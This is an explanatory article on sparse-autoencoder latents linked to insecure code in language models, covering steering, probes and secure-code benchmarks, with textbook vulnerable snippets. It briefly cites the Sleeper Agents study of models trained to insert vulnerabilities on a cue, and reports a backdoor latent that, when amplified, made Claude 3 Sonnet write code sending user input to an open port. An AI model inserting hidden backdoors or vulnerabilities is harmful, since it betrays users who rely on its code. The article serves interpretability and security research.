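# Insecure-code latents in language models and steering toward secure code

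## What is an insecure-code latent, and how does one steer with it?

Large language models now write a large share of new software, and some of it contains long-known security flaws. An insecure-code latent is a component of a model's internal activity that correlates with such flaws. Researchers find latents by training a second, smaller network to break the model's activations into parts, and occasionally one of these parts is active on vulnerable code. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported one in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Steering means changing this internal activity while the model generates, without changing its weights or prompt. If raising a latent makes a model write less secure code, lowering it might make the code safer, and several groups have tried this.

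### Four flaws in code

SQL injection is the standard example. A program has to look up a user in a database, and it builds the query (in SQL, the language in which databases take commands) by gluing the user's input into a string:

```python
# vulnerable
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)

# safe
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
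```

If someone types `' OR '1'='1` as a name, the condition becomes `name = '' OR '1'='1'`. This is true for every row, so the program returns the whole table. In the safe version, the question mark is a placeholder. The database receives the query and the name separately and treats the name as a plain value, whatever characters it contains.

A buffer overflow is the classic flaw of the C language:

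```c
char buf[16];

gets(buf);                        /* vulnerable */

fgets(buf, sizeof buf, stdin);    /* safe */
```

`gets` copies a line of input into `buf` but takes no argument for its size. A line of 40 characters runs past the end of `buf` and overwrites whatever the program keeps next to it in memory. That can include the function's return address, and an attacker who controls that address can control what the program does next. `fgets` takes the size and stops after 15 characters, which leaves one byte for the end-of-string marker.

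With a hard-coded password the trouble is where the secret sits:

```python
# vulnerable
db = connect(user="admin", password="Winter2024!")

# safe
db = connect(user="admin", password=os.environ["DB_PASSWORD"])
```

Anyone who can read the source code, or an old copy of it, has the password, and the owner can't change it without changing the program.

A backdoor is a flaw that somebody put in on purpose:

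```python
def check_login(user, password):
    if password == "letmein-7731":
        return True
    return verify_hash(user, password)
```

All other passwords go through the normal check. Whoever added the first `if` can log in as anyone. The code looks a lot like the careless hard-coded password, and differs mostly in the author's intent.

Current models still often write insecure code, though the rate depends heavily on the task. On CWEval, a benchmark of short single functions, Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, found that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon produced code that was both working and secure 73 to 75% of the time. Results are much worse on larger tasks. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six coding agents 450 tasks cut from projects with known vulnerabilities, with instructions that never mentioned security. Between 73.6%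 and 91.3% of the results worked, but even the best agent, running Claude Fable 5, produced working and secure code on only 25.1% of the tasks. The rate also depends on the kind of flaw. The security company Veracode (2026) put the average security pass rate at 62% in October 2026. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, reports that this average includes 83.7% for SQL injection, the textbook flaw, but only 18% for cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs a script that an attacker typed in as ordinary text.

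### From the residual stream to a latent

A model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the SQL example, the two versions diverge after `WHERE name = `, where the model writes either a quotation mark, followed by the string-joining, or a question mark. Steering is an attempt to influence that choice by changing the model's internal activations.

For each token the model computes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. This vector is the residual stream. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, who use steering to get safer code, write it in roughly this way for layer l:

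```
a_0 = embedding(token)
a'  = a_(l-1) + attention(a_(l-1))
a_l = a' + MLP(a')
```

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the stream, and after the last layer the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Steering is simple because a researcher can add a vector to the stream in the same way. Adding one after layer 15 changes the input to layer 16 and, through it, the input to every later layer.

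The hard part is choosing which vector to add, because the individual numbers in the stream mean little by themselves. The usual hypothesis is that a model represents concepts as directions in this space, and fits in far more concepts than there are dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for getting the directions back out. It has two layers, an encoder that computes an activation z_i for each latent and a decoder that rebuilds the original vector x as a weighted sum:

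```
z_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)
x̂   = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + ... + z_F d_F
```

Here w_i and b_i are learned weights and a learned bias, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and F is the number of latents. The vector d_i is the decoder direction of latent i, with its length set to 1 to keep things simple. Training looks for the weights that minimise

```
|x − x̂|² + λ (z_1 + z_2 + ... + z_F)
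```

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activation, with λ setting the balance between them. The second term drives most activations to zero on any given token, which is where the word "sparse" comes from.

Templeton and colleagues, who call latents "features", trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the latents left up to 35% unaccounted for. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

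Nobody specifies in advance which concepts an SAE should recover, so after training each latent has only a number. People or another language model then name it by looking at the text on which it is most active. Before trusting a name, Templeton and colleagues wanted evidence that the concept is reliably present when the latent is active and that changing the latent changes the output accordingly.

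One of their latents, for errors in code, is an example of such an argument. It was active on a misspelt variable name in Python and on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It was also active on division by zero and array overflows. These results show only what the latent responds to, so they also steered with it. When they held it at three times its maximum, the model made up an error message for a correct function. When they held it at minus five times its maximum, the model gave the answer that a buggy function would have returned without the bug.

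The latent's name is still an interpretation. Weak activations matched the proposed concepts less well than strong ones, and the team had more trouble measuring the opposite failure, where the concept is present but the latent stays at zero. A latent for vulnerabilities can also be active on both vulnerable code and discussions of vulnerabilities, so its activity does not prove that the code being processed is vulnerable.

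### Clamping a latent

To clamp a latent is to hold it at a chosen value c during generation. The procedure that Templeton and colleagues used first splits the residual stream into the part the SAE reconstructs and the part it misses, so that x = x̂ + error. It then replaces z_j, the activation of the latent in question, with c inside the reconstruction, and leaves the error alone. All the other terms cancel, and what remains is

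```
x' = x + (c − z_j) d_j
```

The later layers then run on x' in place of x. Templeton and colleagues applied the change at every token position.

A toy model with three dimensions and four latents shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream at some token is x = (1, 2, 1), the decoder bias is zero, and latent 3 is the insecure-code latent.

| Latent | Encoder weights | Bias | Before ReLU | Activation z | Direction d |
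|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| 4 | (0, −1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |

The reconstruction is 2 × (0, 1, 0) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0.9, 2, 1.2). The error is what is left over, (0.1, 0, −0.2).

Take amplifying first. If the highest activation of latent 3 on the SAE's training data was 4, a researcher might clamp it to twice that, c = 8:

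```
x' = (1, 2, 1) + (8 − 1.5) × (0.6, 0, 0.8)
   = (1, 2, 1) + (3.9, 0, 5.2)
   = (4.9, 2, 6.2)
```

Ablating means clamping to zero, c = 0:

```
x' = (1, 2, 1) + (0 − 1.5) × (0.6, 0, 0.8)
   = (1, 2, 1) − (0.9, 0, 1.2)
   = (0.1, 2, −0.2)
```

That is latent 2's contribution plus the error. If some of the information about insecure code is in the error or in another latent, ablation doesn't remove it.

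The two operations also differ on tokens where latent 3 is already at zero. Ablation changes nothing there, whereas clamping to 8 pushes the stream slightly harder than it does on tokens where the latent is active. A researcher who wants to push away from insecure code on every token can choose a negative c. The encoder never produces a negative activation, but the formula still works and adds a negative multiple of the direction. With c = −4, the toy stream becomes (−2.3, 2, −3.4).

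Large values have side effects, partly because the latents' directions overlap. In the toy example, passing the amplified vector (4.9, 2, 6.2) back through the encoder raises latent 1 from 0 to 2.9 and latent 4 from 0 to 4.2, and gives 10.6 for latent 3 instead of 8. Having only three dimensions exaggerates the overlap, but directions overlap in real models too.

Researchers have to find a usable value by trial and error. Templeton and colleagues mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times a latent's observed maximum, and they typically had to go outside the observed range to see an interesting change. They guess this is because ordinary text activates several related latents together, while clamping changes only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

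### Steering vectors and probes

There is a way to get a direction without any SAE. The researcher collects matched examples of secure and insecure code, runs the model on all of them, records the residual stream at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. Wendlinger and colleagues set out the method for code security as

```
v  = mean(activations on secure code) − mean(activations on insecure code)
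x' = x + α v
```

where α is the strength of the push. Suppose two secure programs give (2, 3, 0) and (2, 1, 0), with mean (2, 2, 0), and their insecure twins give (1, 3, 2) and (1, 1, 0), with mean (1, 2, 1). Then v = (1, 0, −1). Adding it once to the toy stream (1, 2, 1) gives (2, 2, 0), and subtracting it once, to get worse code on purpose, gives (0, 2, 2).

Steering vectors and latents differ mainly in when they require human work. A steering vector needs labelled pairs from the start. With an SAE, the labelling comes after training, when somebody has to search a dictionary of perhaps millions of latents for the right one, and may not find it. A steering vector requires no such search, but it will pick up any systematic difference between the secure and insecure examples, such as the secure ones being longer or containing more error handling. A smaller difference is that the push α v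 is the same on every token, while the size of a clamp, c − z_j, depends on how active the latent already was.

In an early, informal test, Templeton and colleagues compared steering with latents to steering with vectors built from only a handful of examples each. The vectors did about as well as the latents on two of the seven concepts tested. On the other five, including errors in code, only the latents gave useful steering. The test favoured latents, because the team built the vectors from so few examples and latent steering was already known to work for all seven concepts. They acknowledged that vectors built from more data could match or beat latents.

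A linear probe starts from the same sort of labelled activations but changes nothing in the model. It is a simple classifier,

```
p = σ(w · x + b)
```

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the estimated probability that the code is, say, insecure. The researcher fits w and b on some programs and tests them on others. If the probe does well on the new programs, the activations carry the information in an easily readable form. Whether the model makes use of that information when it picks the next token is another matter, and it takes an intervention such as steering to test it.

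### Scoring the code that comes out

Most studies choose the flaws they test from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the non-profit MITRE. SQL injection is CWE-89, and a hard-coded password falls under CWE-798. Calling the C function `gets` falls under CWE-242 (use of an inherently dangerous function), and a backdoor falls under CWE-506 (embedded malicious code).

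An evaluator then has to decide whether a program has the flaw. A static analyser, such as CodeQL, Semgrep or Bandit, looks for known insecure patterns in the code without running it. This takes little compute and works even on fragments that would not run, but analysers can miss entire classes of flaw, as *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) found with integer overflows in C. An evaluator can instead run the program and attack it, as CWEval does. Each of its 119 tasks has one set of tests that checks whether the function does its job and another that feeds it a malicious input.

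Three numbers come out of such evaluations. The vulnerability rate is the share of generated programs that the evaluator flags for the flaw under test. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes the functional tests, with no regard to security. The secure-pass rate is the chance that a single attempt is both functionally correct and free of the flaw; Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, call it func-sec@1. When a model makes n attempts at a task and p of them work, the general formula for the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

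```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − p, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing k items from n. For k = 1 this comes down to p/n. The secure-pass version replaces p with the number of attempts that are working and secure, and a benchmark averages the result over its tasks.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one task. Of these, 80 work, 60 both work and are secure, and the evaluator flags 30 as vulnerable, including some that don't work. The vulnerability rate is 30%, pass@1 is 80% and the secure-pass rate is 60%. The 20-point gap between the last two is the share of attempts that work but are insecure. These are the dangerous ones, because a developer who only checks that the program runs will accept them. Santos de Moura and colleagues measured this gap on CWEval. Among the newest flagship models they tested, it ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

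A lower vulnerability rate doesn't by itself show that steering helped. Suppose the rate drops from 30% to 10%, but pass@1 falls to 40% at the same time. The secure-pass rate can then be no higher than 40%, and the developer gets less usable code than before. In the extreme case, as Wu and colleagues point out, a program that does nothing passes every security test.

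## Which insecure-code latents have been found, and what happens when they are amplified?

The best-documented insecure-code latents are in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues described three: one for unsafe code, one for errors in code and one for backdoors. Their paper came out in May 2024 but wasn't posted to a preprint server until May 2026. When they amplified each latent, the model's output changed roughly as the latent's name suggests. The evidence is thin, with only one to three samples per latent, and researchers working with open models have had more trouble getting similar effects.

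### Three latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Each latent's identifier has two parts separated by a slash. The first is the dictionary, either "1M" (the SAE with 1,048,576 latents) or "34M" (the SAE with 33,554,432). The second is the latent's index.

| Latent | Identifier | Text and code that activate it | Images that activate it | Output when amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 1M/570621 | Security vulnerabilities, both in code and in discussion | People getting round security measures | A C program with a buffer overflow and a memory leak |
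| Code error | 1M/1013764 | Bugs and exceptions | None reported | An error message for correct code |
| Backdoor | 34M/1385669 | Discussions of backdoors | Hidden cameras and audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers, jewellery with a hidden USB drive | Code that opens a network port and sends user input to it |

The images are surprising because the team trained the SAEs only on text. They suggest that the unsafe-code latent represents something broader than C or Python syntax, closer to getting past security in general.

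The team usually found latents by running one or two prompts about a concept and checking which latents were active. For the unsafe-code latent, they used a set of secure and vulnerable programs adapted from *Sleeper Agents*, an earlier study in which Anthropic trained models to insert vulnerabilities when given a cue. They fitted a linear classifier to the latents' activations on these programs and looked for latents that helped distinguish the two groups. The latent's name is therefore based partly on comparing vulnerable code with secure code, which is the right comparison. But the set was small, and the team doesn't report how well this latent separates the groups by itself.

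Templeton and colleagues checked the code-error latent most thoroughly. Besides the tests with a misspelt variable, they looked through the text on which the latent is most active. They list a function called `thisFunctionCrashes`, a Python request to `wrong.host.badssl.com` (a test site whose security certificate is wrong on purpose), a macro that divides 1 by 0, and a C++ call to `hahahaICrash`. Much of this code was written to fail. These examples fit the latent's name, but a latent for code that crashes need not be active on insecure code. A program with an SQL injection vulnerability, for example, normally runs without any error message. The team also suspects that the model has many other latents for particular kinds of error.

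For the unsafe-code and backdoor latents, the published checks are the text that activates each most strongly, the images, and one clamping sample each. Templeton and colleagues also had a stricter test, in which Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, scored about 1,000 activations of a latent from 0 (unrelated to the proposed concept) to 3 (a clean match). They report these scores for four showcase latents, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for the code latents.

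### What clamping did

For the unsafe-code latent, the test case was a short C program that copies a string. The team compared the model's normal output with its output when they clamped the latent to five times its observed maximum. In both versions `str1` holds "Hello, World!", which is 13 characters long. These are the lines that matter, with comments added:

```c
/* unsteered */
char *dest = malloc(strlen(str1) + 1);   /* reserves 14 bytes */
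strcpy(dest, str1);                      /* copies 14 bytes */
printf("%s\n", dest);
free(dest);

/* unsafe-code latent at 5 times its maximum */
char *dest = malloc(strlen(str1));       /* reserves 13 bytes */
strcpy(dest, str1);                      /* still copies 14 bytes */
printf("%s", dest);
```

`strcpy` copies the one-byte end-of-string marker, but `strlen` doesn't count it, so the buffer has to be one byte longer than the length `strlen` returns. The unsteered program adds this byte, but the steered program doesn't, so its `strcpy` call writes one byte past the end of the buffer. The steered program also never calls `free` to release the memory. The two programs are identical up to the argument of `malloc`, so the prompt can't have included any code past that point.

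This is a realistic mistake. Memory allocators commonly round requests up, so the program would usually still print its greeting, and a developer who only ran it would notice nothing wrong. It is less clear that the latent is specifically about security. In a program this short, a missing `free` is mostly a matter of tidiness, and the steered version also dropped the line break from the printed text, which has nothing to do with security. One sample isn't enough to tell whether the latent makes the model write insecure code or just sloppy code.

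A single sample also can't show how often the error occurs. Forgetting the extra byte is a common error in C, and Claude 3 Sonnet presumably made it sometimes without steering. If it did so in 10% of samples, a clean unsteered program and a flawed steered one would turn up together 9% of the time even if clamping did nothing, and more often if somebody chose the pair from several attempts. Ruling this out would require something like 100 completions of each of several prompts, with and without the clamp, and a control that clamps an unrelated latent equally hard. Templeton and colleagues report no comparable test for the code latents, and they caution that they haven't shown any latent to be useful for safety.

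The backdoor sample is stronger evidence in one respect. With the backdoor latent amplified, the model wrote code that opens a port and sends the user's input to it, with helpful comments and variable names such as `socket_backdoor`. Hardly anyone writes that name by accident, so chance is a much less plausible explanation here than for the missing byte, unless the prompt asked for something of the kind. The team describes the sample in one sentence and doesn't include the program, the prompt or the strength of the clamp. Since someone hiding a backdoor wouldn't label it, the model seems to have produced a textbook illustration of one, which makes sense for a latent that is most active on discussions of backdoors.

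When the code-error latent was amplified, the model produced a made-up error message for correct code. Because the model wrongly predicted a failure rather than writing a bug, this sample is not evidence that the latent makes a model write faulty code.

One result suggests that suppressing the code-error latent might improve code. The team showed the model the function with the misspelt variable, added the `>>>` that Python displays when it is ready for input, and clamped the latent to minus five times its maximum. The model then rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. The team call this result delicate because it depended on details of the prompt. They report no such test for the unsafe-code latent, so it is unclear whether suppressing it makes code safer. A later method called THEA tries to make code safer using sparse latents.

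### Talking about a flaw, recognising it and writing it

A latent can activate on discussion of vulnerabilities, activate on a risky pattern in code, or cause the model to write that pattern. Some latents do more than one of these, and the unsafe-code latent may do all three, but each role needs its own evidence.

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a clear example of a latent for talk about software vulnerabilities. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, lists it as number 5979 in a dictionary of 24,576 latents trained on the residual stream just before the model's last layer. GPT-3.5 labelled it "software vulnerabilities and related terms". Neuronpedia also shows which next words the latent's direction raises the scores of most, calculated by multiplying the direction by the matrix the model uses to score next tokens. The top words are "CVE" (Common Vulnerabilities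 and Exposures, the public list of known flaws in particular products), with a score of 2.15, and "vulnerability", with 1.91. "Exploit" and "patched" are further down.

These are words from security news, and the dictionary's training text came from web pages. The latent is active on 0.25% of tokens. Amplifying it should push GPT-2 towards sentences about vulnerabilities, but nothing in its output words suggests that the model would leave out a `+ 1`. Claude 3 Sonnet has a similar latent, 1M/598678, for the word "vulnerability" in security contexts. It is in the same dictionary as the unsafe-code latent, so that dictionary represents the word and the code at least partly separately.

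The evidence for latents that recognise faulty code comes from Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* They ran pairs of buggy and corrected Java functions through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B and kept the latents whose activations differed most between the two versions. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on those latents alone. The best F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bugs caught, was 0.89 out of a possible 1. That score comes from the smallest of three datasets, with 90 bugs, and rests on about 36 test snippets. The best scores on the two larger datasets were 0.76 and 0.67.

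Melo and colleagues mostly studied ordinary bugs. In one example, a GPT-2 latent is most active where a function joins the parts of a database address, and the bug is a stray slash. They selected latents by the absolute difference in activation between the buggy and corrected code, so some may be more active on the corrected version. They didn't steer with any of these latents, so the study doesn't show whether amplifying them would make a model write such bugs.

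A latent can recognise insecure code without making the model write it, because the encoder weights determine when the latent is active and the separate decoder weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) calls the encoder "detective" and the decoder "generative". A strongly active latent may also have little effect on the next word. When Templeton and colleagues ablated latents one at a time on prompts unrelated to code, a latent's activation correlated only weakly (0.12) with the effect of removing it.

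A component may affect how a model judges code without affecting the code it writes. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) reports that switching off fewer than 0.2% of the neurons in one layer cut a model's ability to detect vulnerabilities by nearly half. These were ordinary neurons, not SAE latents. The model's task was to classify finished code, so the result doesn't show whether the same neurons affect the code it writes.

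### Latents in open dictionaries

Several groups have published SAEs for open models, so anyone can look for an insecure-code latent and clamp it. The closest published attempt seems to be *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025). Tahimic and Cheng used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, to study whether code is correct, not whether it is secure. Their method and the problems they ran into would both apply to security as well.

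They gave the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 short Python problems and counted an answer as correct if it passed all three tests. For each problem, they recorded the latents at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. To predict failures, they chose the latent whose activation strength differed most, relative to its spread, between problems the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. To steer, they chose the latent that was active much more often in one group than in the other. These were different latents.

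Latent 5441 in layer 19 only weakly predicts when the model will answer incorrectly. Tahimic and Cheng report an AUROC of about 0.6, where guessing or giving every answer the same label gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. The latent's F1 of 0.82 is about what a rule that called every answer incorrect would score, because the model solved only 29.9% of the problems.

Amplifying the latent they had selected for incorrect code, number 2853 in layer 25, failed. They used the steering-vector formula, which adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the residual stream, and after searching for the best multiple they chose 287. In their printed example, the model answered a question about the volume of a sphere with a string of 8s, and the latent's top output words were variants of "eight". Removing the latent's direction from the model's weights fixed only 2.2% of the incorrect programs,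 whereas removing a control latent, chosen because it did not distinguish correct from incorrect code, fixed 5.5%.

Amplifying the control latent at 287 also did heavy damage. Steering hard enough in almost any direction will break something, which is why the missing control matters for the buffer overflow in Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude's C program was coherent, so general damage isn't the obvious explanation for the overflow, but mild damage might well look like careless coding.

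Tahimic and Cheng had more success with latent 11225 in layer 16, which they selected for correct code. Removing its direction from the weights broke 83.6% of the programs that had been correct, against 19.0% for the control, so the model seems to need this direction to write working code. Amplifying it with a multiple of 29 fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Since 29.9% of the programs were correct at the start, this is a net loss of about 1.5 percentage points. They suggest steering only when the predicting latent signals an error, but that would be hard to do well with a predictor this weak.

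Researchers have used other open dictionaries to steer models on other subjects. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released dictionaries for seven Qwen models. It suppressed a latent for Chinese to stop a model from slipping into Chinese partway through an English answer, and amplified one for classical Chinese to change the style of a story. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used its dictionaries to make smaller Qwen3 models refuse requests. There seems to be no published test that amplifies an insecure-code latent from Llama Scope, a set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which accompanied a public steering demo for Llama 3 8B, doesn't mention such a latent. But Goodfire filtered out many harmful latents before the release, so one may have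 existed. The company has since retired the demo. A later section covers relevant latents found in models fine-tuned on insecure code.

The size of these dictionaries may be part of the explanation. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE tends to have a latent for a concept only if the concept is common enough in the training text. In a dictionary with N live latents, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent if it occurred slightly less than once in N tokens, or about once in a million for the 1M dictionary. The Gemma dictionaries that Melo and colleagues used have 16,384 latents, and the largest in *Qwen-Scope* have about 128,000. If the same rule roughly holds for them, a flaw would have to appear about once in every 16,000 or 128,000 tokens to get its own latent, and buffers that are one byte too short are surely much rarer than that. Small dictionaries should then have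 latents for broad topics, like the "CVE" latent in GPT-2, but few for particular flaws. The training text matters too. He and colleagues used educational web pages and Goodfire used chat logs, neither of which is mainly code.

Finding the right latent may not be enough to get safer code. Goodfire found that some latents reliably changed Llama's behaviour, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Their dictionary also often contained several latents that were active on similar text. Amplifying one was normally enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing the behaviour frequently required setting several to negative values at once. Goodfire suggests that other components of the model may restore what a suppressed latent would have contributed. If this applies to insecure code, a latent that reliably produces buffer overflows when amplified could still do very little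 when suppressed.

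## Does a model register that code is insecure while writing it?

To some extent it does. A linear probe can often tell vulnerable code from secure code by reading a model's activations, even when the model does no better than chance when asked. But the signal is much clearer when comparing two versions of the same program than when examining a single program, and most of the evidence comes from models reading finished code rather than writing it. Steering relies on this signal because a direction for security can exist only if activations differ consistently between secure and insecure code.

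When a model writes code rather than reads it, a flaw doesn't exist until the model produces it. In the SQL example, the vulnerable and safe versions are identical up to `WHERE name = `. A model's activations depend only on the tokens so far, so at that point they are the same for both versions. At most they reflect which version the model is likely to write next, not a flaw in the code. One token later the activations can differ, but by then the model has started writing one of the versions. To find out whether a model registers a flaw in time to avoid it, a researcher would have to predict the flaw from the activations just before it appears.

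There is less evidence about whether models register flaws while writing code. Tahimic and Cheng could predict wrong answers only weakly before the model wrote any code. For security, Wendlinger and colleagues report that models are often "aware" of a flaw during generation (see the section on steering vectors). The studies below mostly test something easier, whether activations differ at all between secure and insecure finished code.

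### Asking a model and reading its activations

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers about code with the information in their activations. It used SVEN, an existing dataset of matched vulnerable and secure programs covering nine kinds of flaw. Four, including SQL injection, occur mostly in Python programs, and the other five, including out-of-bounds writes (such as buffer overflows), occur mostly in C.

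In the prompting test, the model received a description of one flaw, two vulnerable examples, two secure examples and a new program, and had to say whether the new program had the flaw. In the probing test, the team recorded the activations at the last token of the input and trained a separate linear probe for each flaw on roughly 50 to 150 programs. They tried every layer and kept the one where the probe had the lowest training loss. Half of the test programs were vulnerable, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

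| Qwen2.5-Coder model | Prompted answer | Probe, code only | Probe, with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 51% | 66% | 69% |
| 7B | 49% | 68% | 79% |
| 14B | 40% | 75% | 82% |

The probes did better on larger models, but the models' answers didn't improve. The 7B model mostly answered that code was secure, so it was right on 74% of the secure programs and 23% of the vulnerable ones. The 14B model scored below 50% only because 27% of its answers weren't a usable yes or no and were counted as wrong. About 55% of its usable answers were right. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made no clear difference (77% on the 7B model), so any information the models hold about security seems to be in a simple form.

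The test set was small. The probes' scores for individual flaws are all multiples of ten points, which suggests ten test programs per flaw, or 90 in total. The 30-point gap between probe and prompt on the 7B model is too large to be chance, but the 7B and 14B probes differ by only three programs.

The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on dozens of labelled programs per flaw, while the prompted model was given four. The "code only" column is more relevant to steering, because a model writing code doesn't normally have labelled examples of the flaw in its prompt. In that column, the probe on the 7B model was right 68% of the time, which is better than guessing but not by a lot.

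A harder test gave a smaller gap in the same direction. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* trained one linear probe per model on pairs of vulnerable and fixed Python functions, then tested it on publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of types absent from the training data. Across five open models, the probes scored the vulnerable version above the fixed one in 61 to 67% of cases where the fix changed a single function. The probes did better than the models' own yes-or-no scores under every prompt the researchers tried. When asked for a written verdict, the models usually gave both versions the same answer, even with step-by-step reasoning.

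Changing a model's activations can also improve its answers about whether code is malicious. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, used 1,500 malicious and 1,500 harmless Python packages to find the neurons that help or hinder detection in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Amplifying the helpful neurons and suppressing the others could raise accuracy, while doing the reverse pushed the model toward giving every package the same label. The size of the effect varied a lot between models. The result suggests that a model's activations contain information its answer doesn't use, though the models in this study were judging code rather than writing it.

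### Naming a flaw after writing it

Sandoval's post *The Format-Reliability Gap* (2026) summarises *Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs*, an April 2026 preprint by Sandoval and colleagues. The post describes models that write code with an SQL injection or a buffer overflow but, when asked whether the code has a vulnerability, often name the flaw, explain why it is dangerous and write the fix.

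Sandoval concludes that the model has already learned what it needs, and that training it on more secure code, the usual remedy, addresses the wrong problem. A second post, *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool* (2026), distinguishes a knowledge deficit, where the model never learned about the flaw, from a deployment failure, where it learned about the flaw but that knowledge doesn't affect what it writes. Both produce insecure code, so they look the same from the outside.

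To find the cause, the team followed security-relevant representations through the layers. In their account, the activations reflect the risky pattern from the early layers on, but this doesn't affect the computation in the middle layers. At the final layer, the pressure to produce fluent, correctly formatted output outweighs the security signal. They call this the Format-Reliability Gap. In the SQL example, it would mean that the model joins strings because that is the more natural way to continue the line, even though its activations mark the pattern as risky.

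The proposed fix is a separate steering vector for each kind of flaw, which strengthens the security signal at the layer where other signals outweigh it. This cut insecure output by up to 74% with almost no extra computation and no fine-tuning, and Sandoval reports that general code quality was preserved. If 74% is a relative reduction, a flaw that appeared in 50% of programs would appear in 13% after steering. That is the best result, so a typical flaw presumably improved less.

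The drop in insecure output is good evidence that the vectors do something useful, but the explanation for the drop is less well supported. If a model can name a flaw afterwards, that doesn't show it registered the flaw while writing, because by then the finished code is in the prompt and the question points the model towards security. Programmers also find bugs on review that they didn't notice while typing.

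False alarms also matter, because a model that calls all code vulnerable would correctly identify every flaw it had written. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Meta's Code Llama 7B leaned this way. It was right on 64% of vulnerable programs and 10% of secure ones, and over a quarter of its answers were unusable. Sandoval's posts give no figure for secure code, so it's hard to say how much of the models' success comes from distinguishing vulnerable code from secure code.

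The success of the steering vectors doesn't show where the failure happens, either. Because the final layer's output directly determines the next token, a vector added there could raise the score of the question mark and lower that of the quotation mark without involving any representation of security. One could check this by testing whether a vector built from SQL code in one style also works on code whose safe version begins with different tokens.

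Other studies give mixed results on how much the last layers matter. The LessWrong post *a steering vector for sql injection vulnerabilities in phi 1* examined Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, and found that the last three layers, 21 to 23, had the largest effect on the tokens that mark an SQL injection. *DeepGuard* (2026), a method for training models to write safer code, combines several layers because the final one may be a poor place to distinguish secure from insecure code, which would fit with a signal that fades at the end. But Yu and colleagues got their best results from the last attention block, while Wendlinger and colleagues found that early and late layers both contribute little to the concept of code security. Sandoval lists as an open question whether the single-layer explanation holds across architectures and model sizes.

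### Why one group's models did well when asked and the other's did badly

The kind of flaw explains part of the difference. Yu and colleagues also prompted a 32B model, and its results varied widely from flaw to flaw. The table shows how often the 7B and 32B models answered correctly on vulnerable and on secure programs.

| Flaw | 7B, vulnerable | 7B, secure | 32B, vulnerable | 32B, secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
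| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 1% | 69% | 99% | 68% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 66% | 72% | 69% | 71% |
| Use of released memory (CWE-416) | 2% | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 15% | 73% | 2% | 100% |

Whether the 32B model appears to recognise insecure code depends on the flaw tested. It recognised SQL injection almost every time, with a fair number of false alarms, but showed no ability to recognise out-of-bounds writes. The 7B model averaged 35% on SQL injection, which is worse than guessing, although probes on its activations got eight or nine of the ten test programs right.

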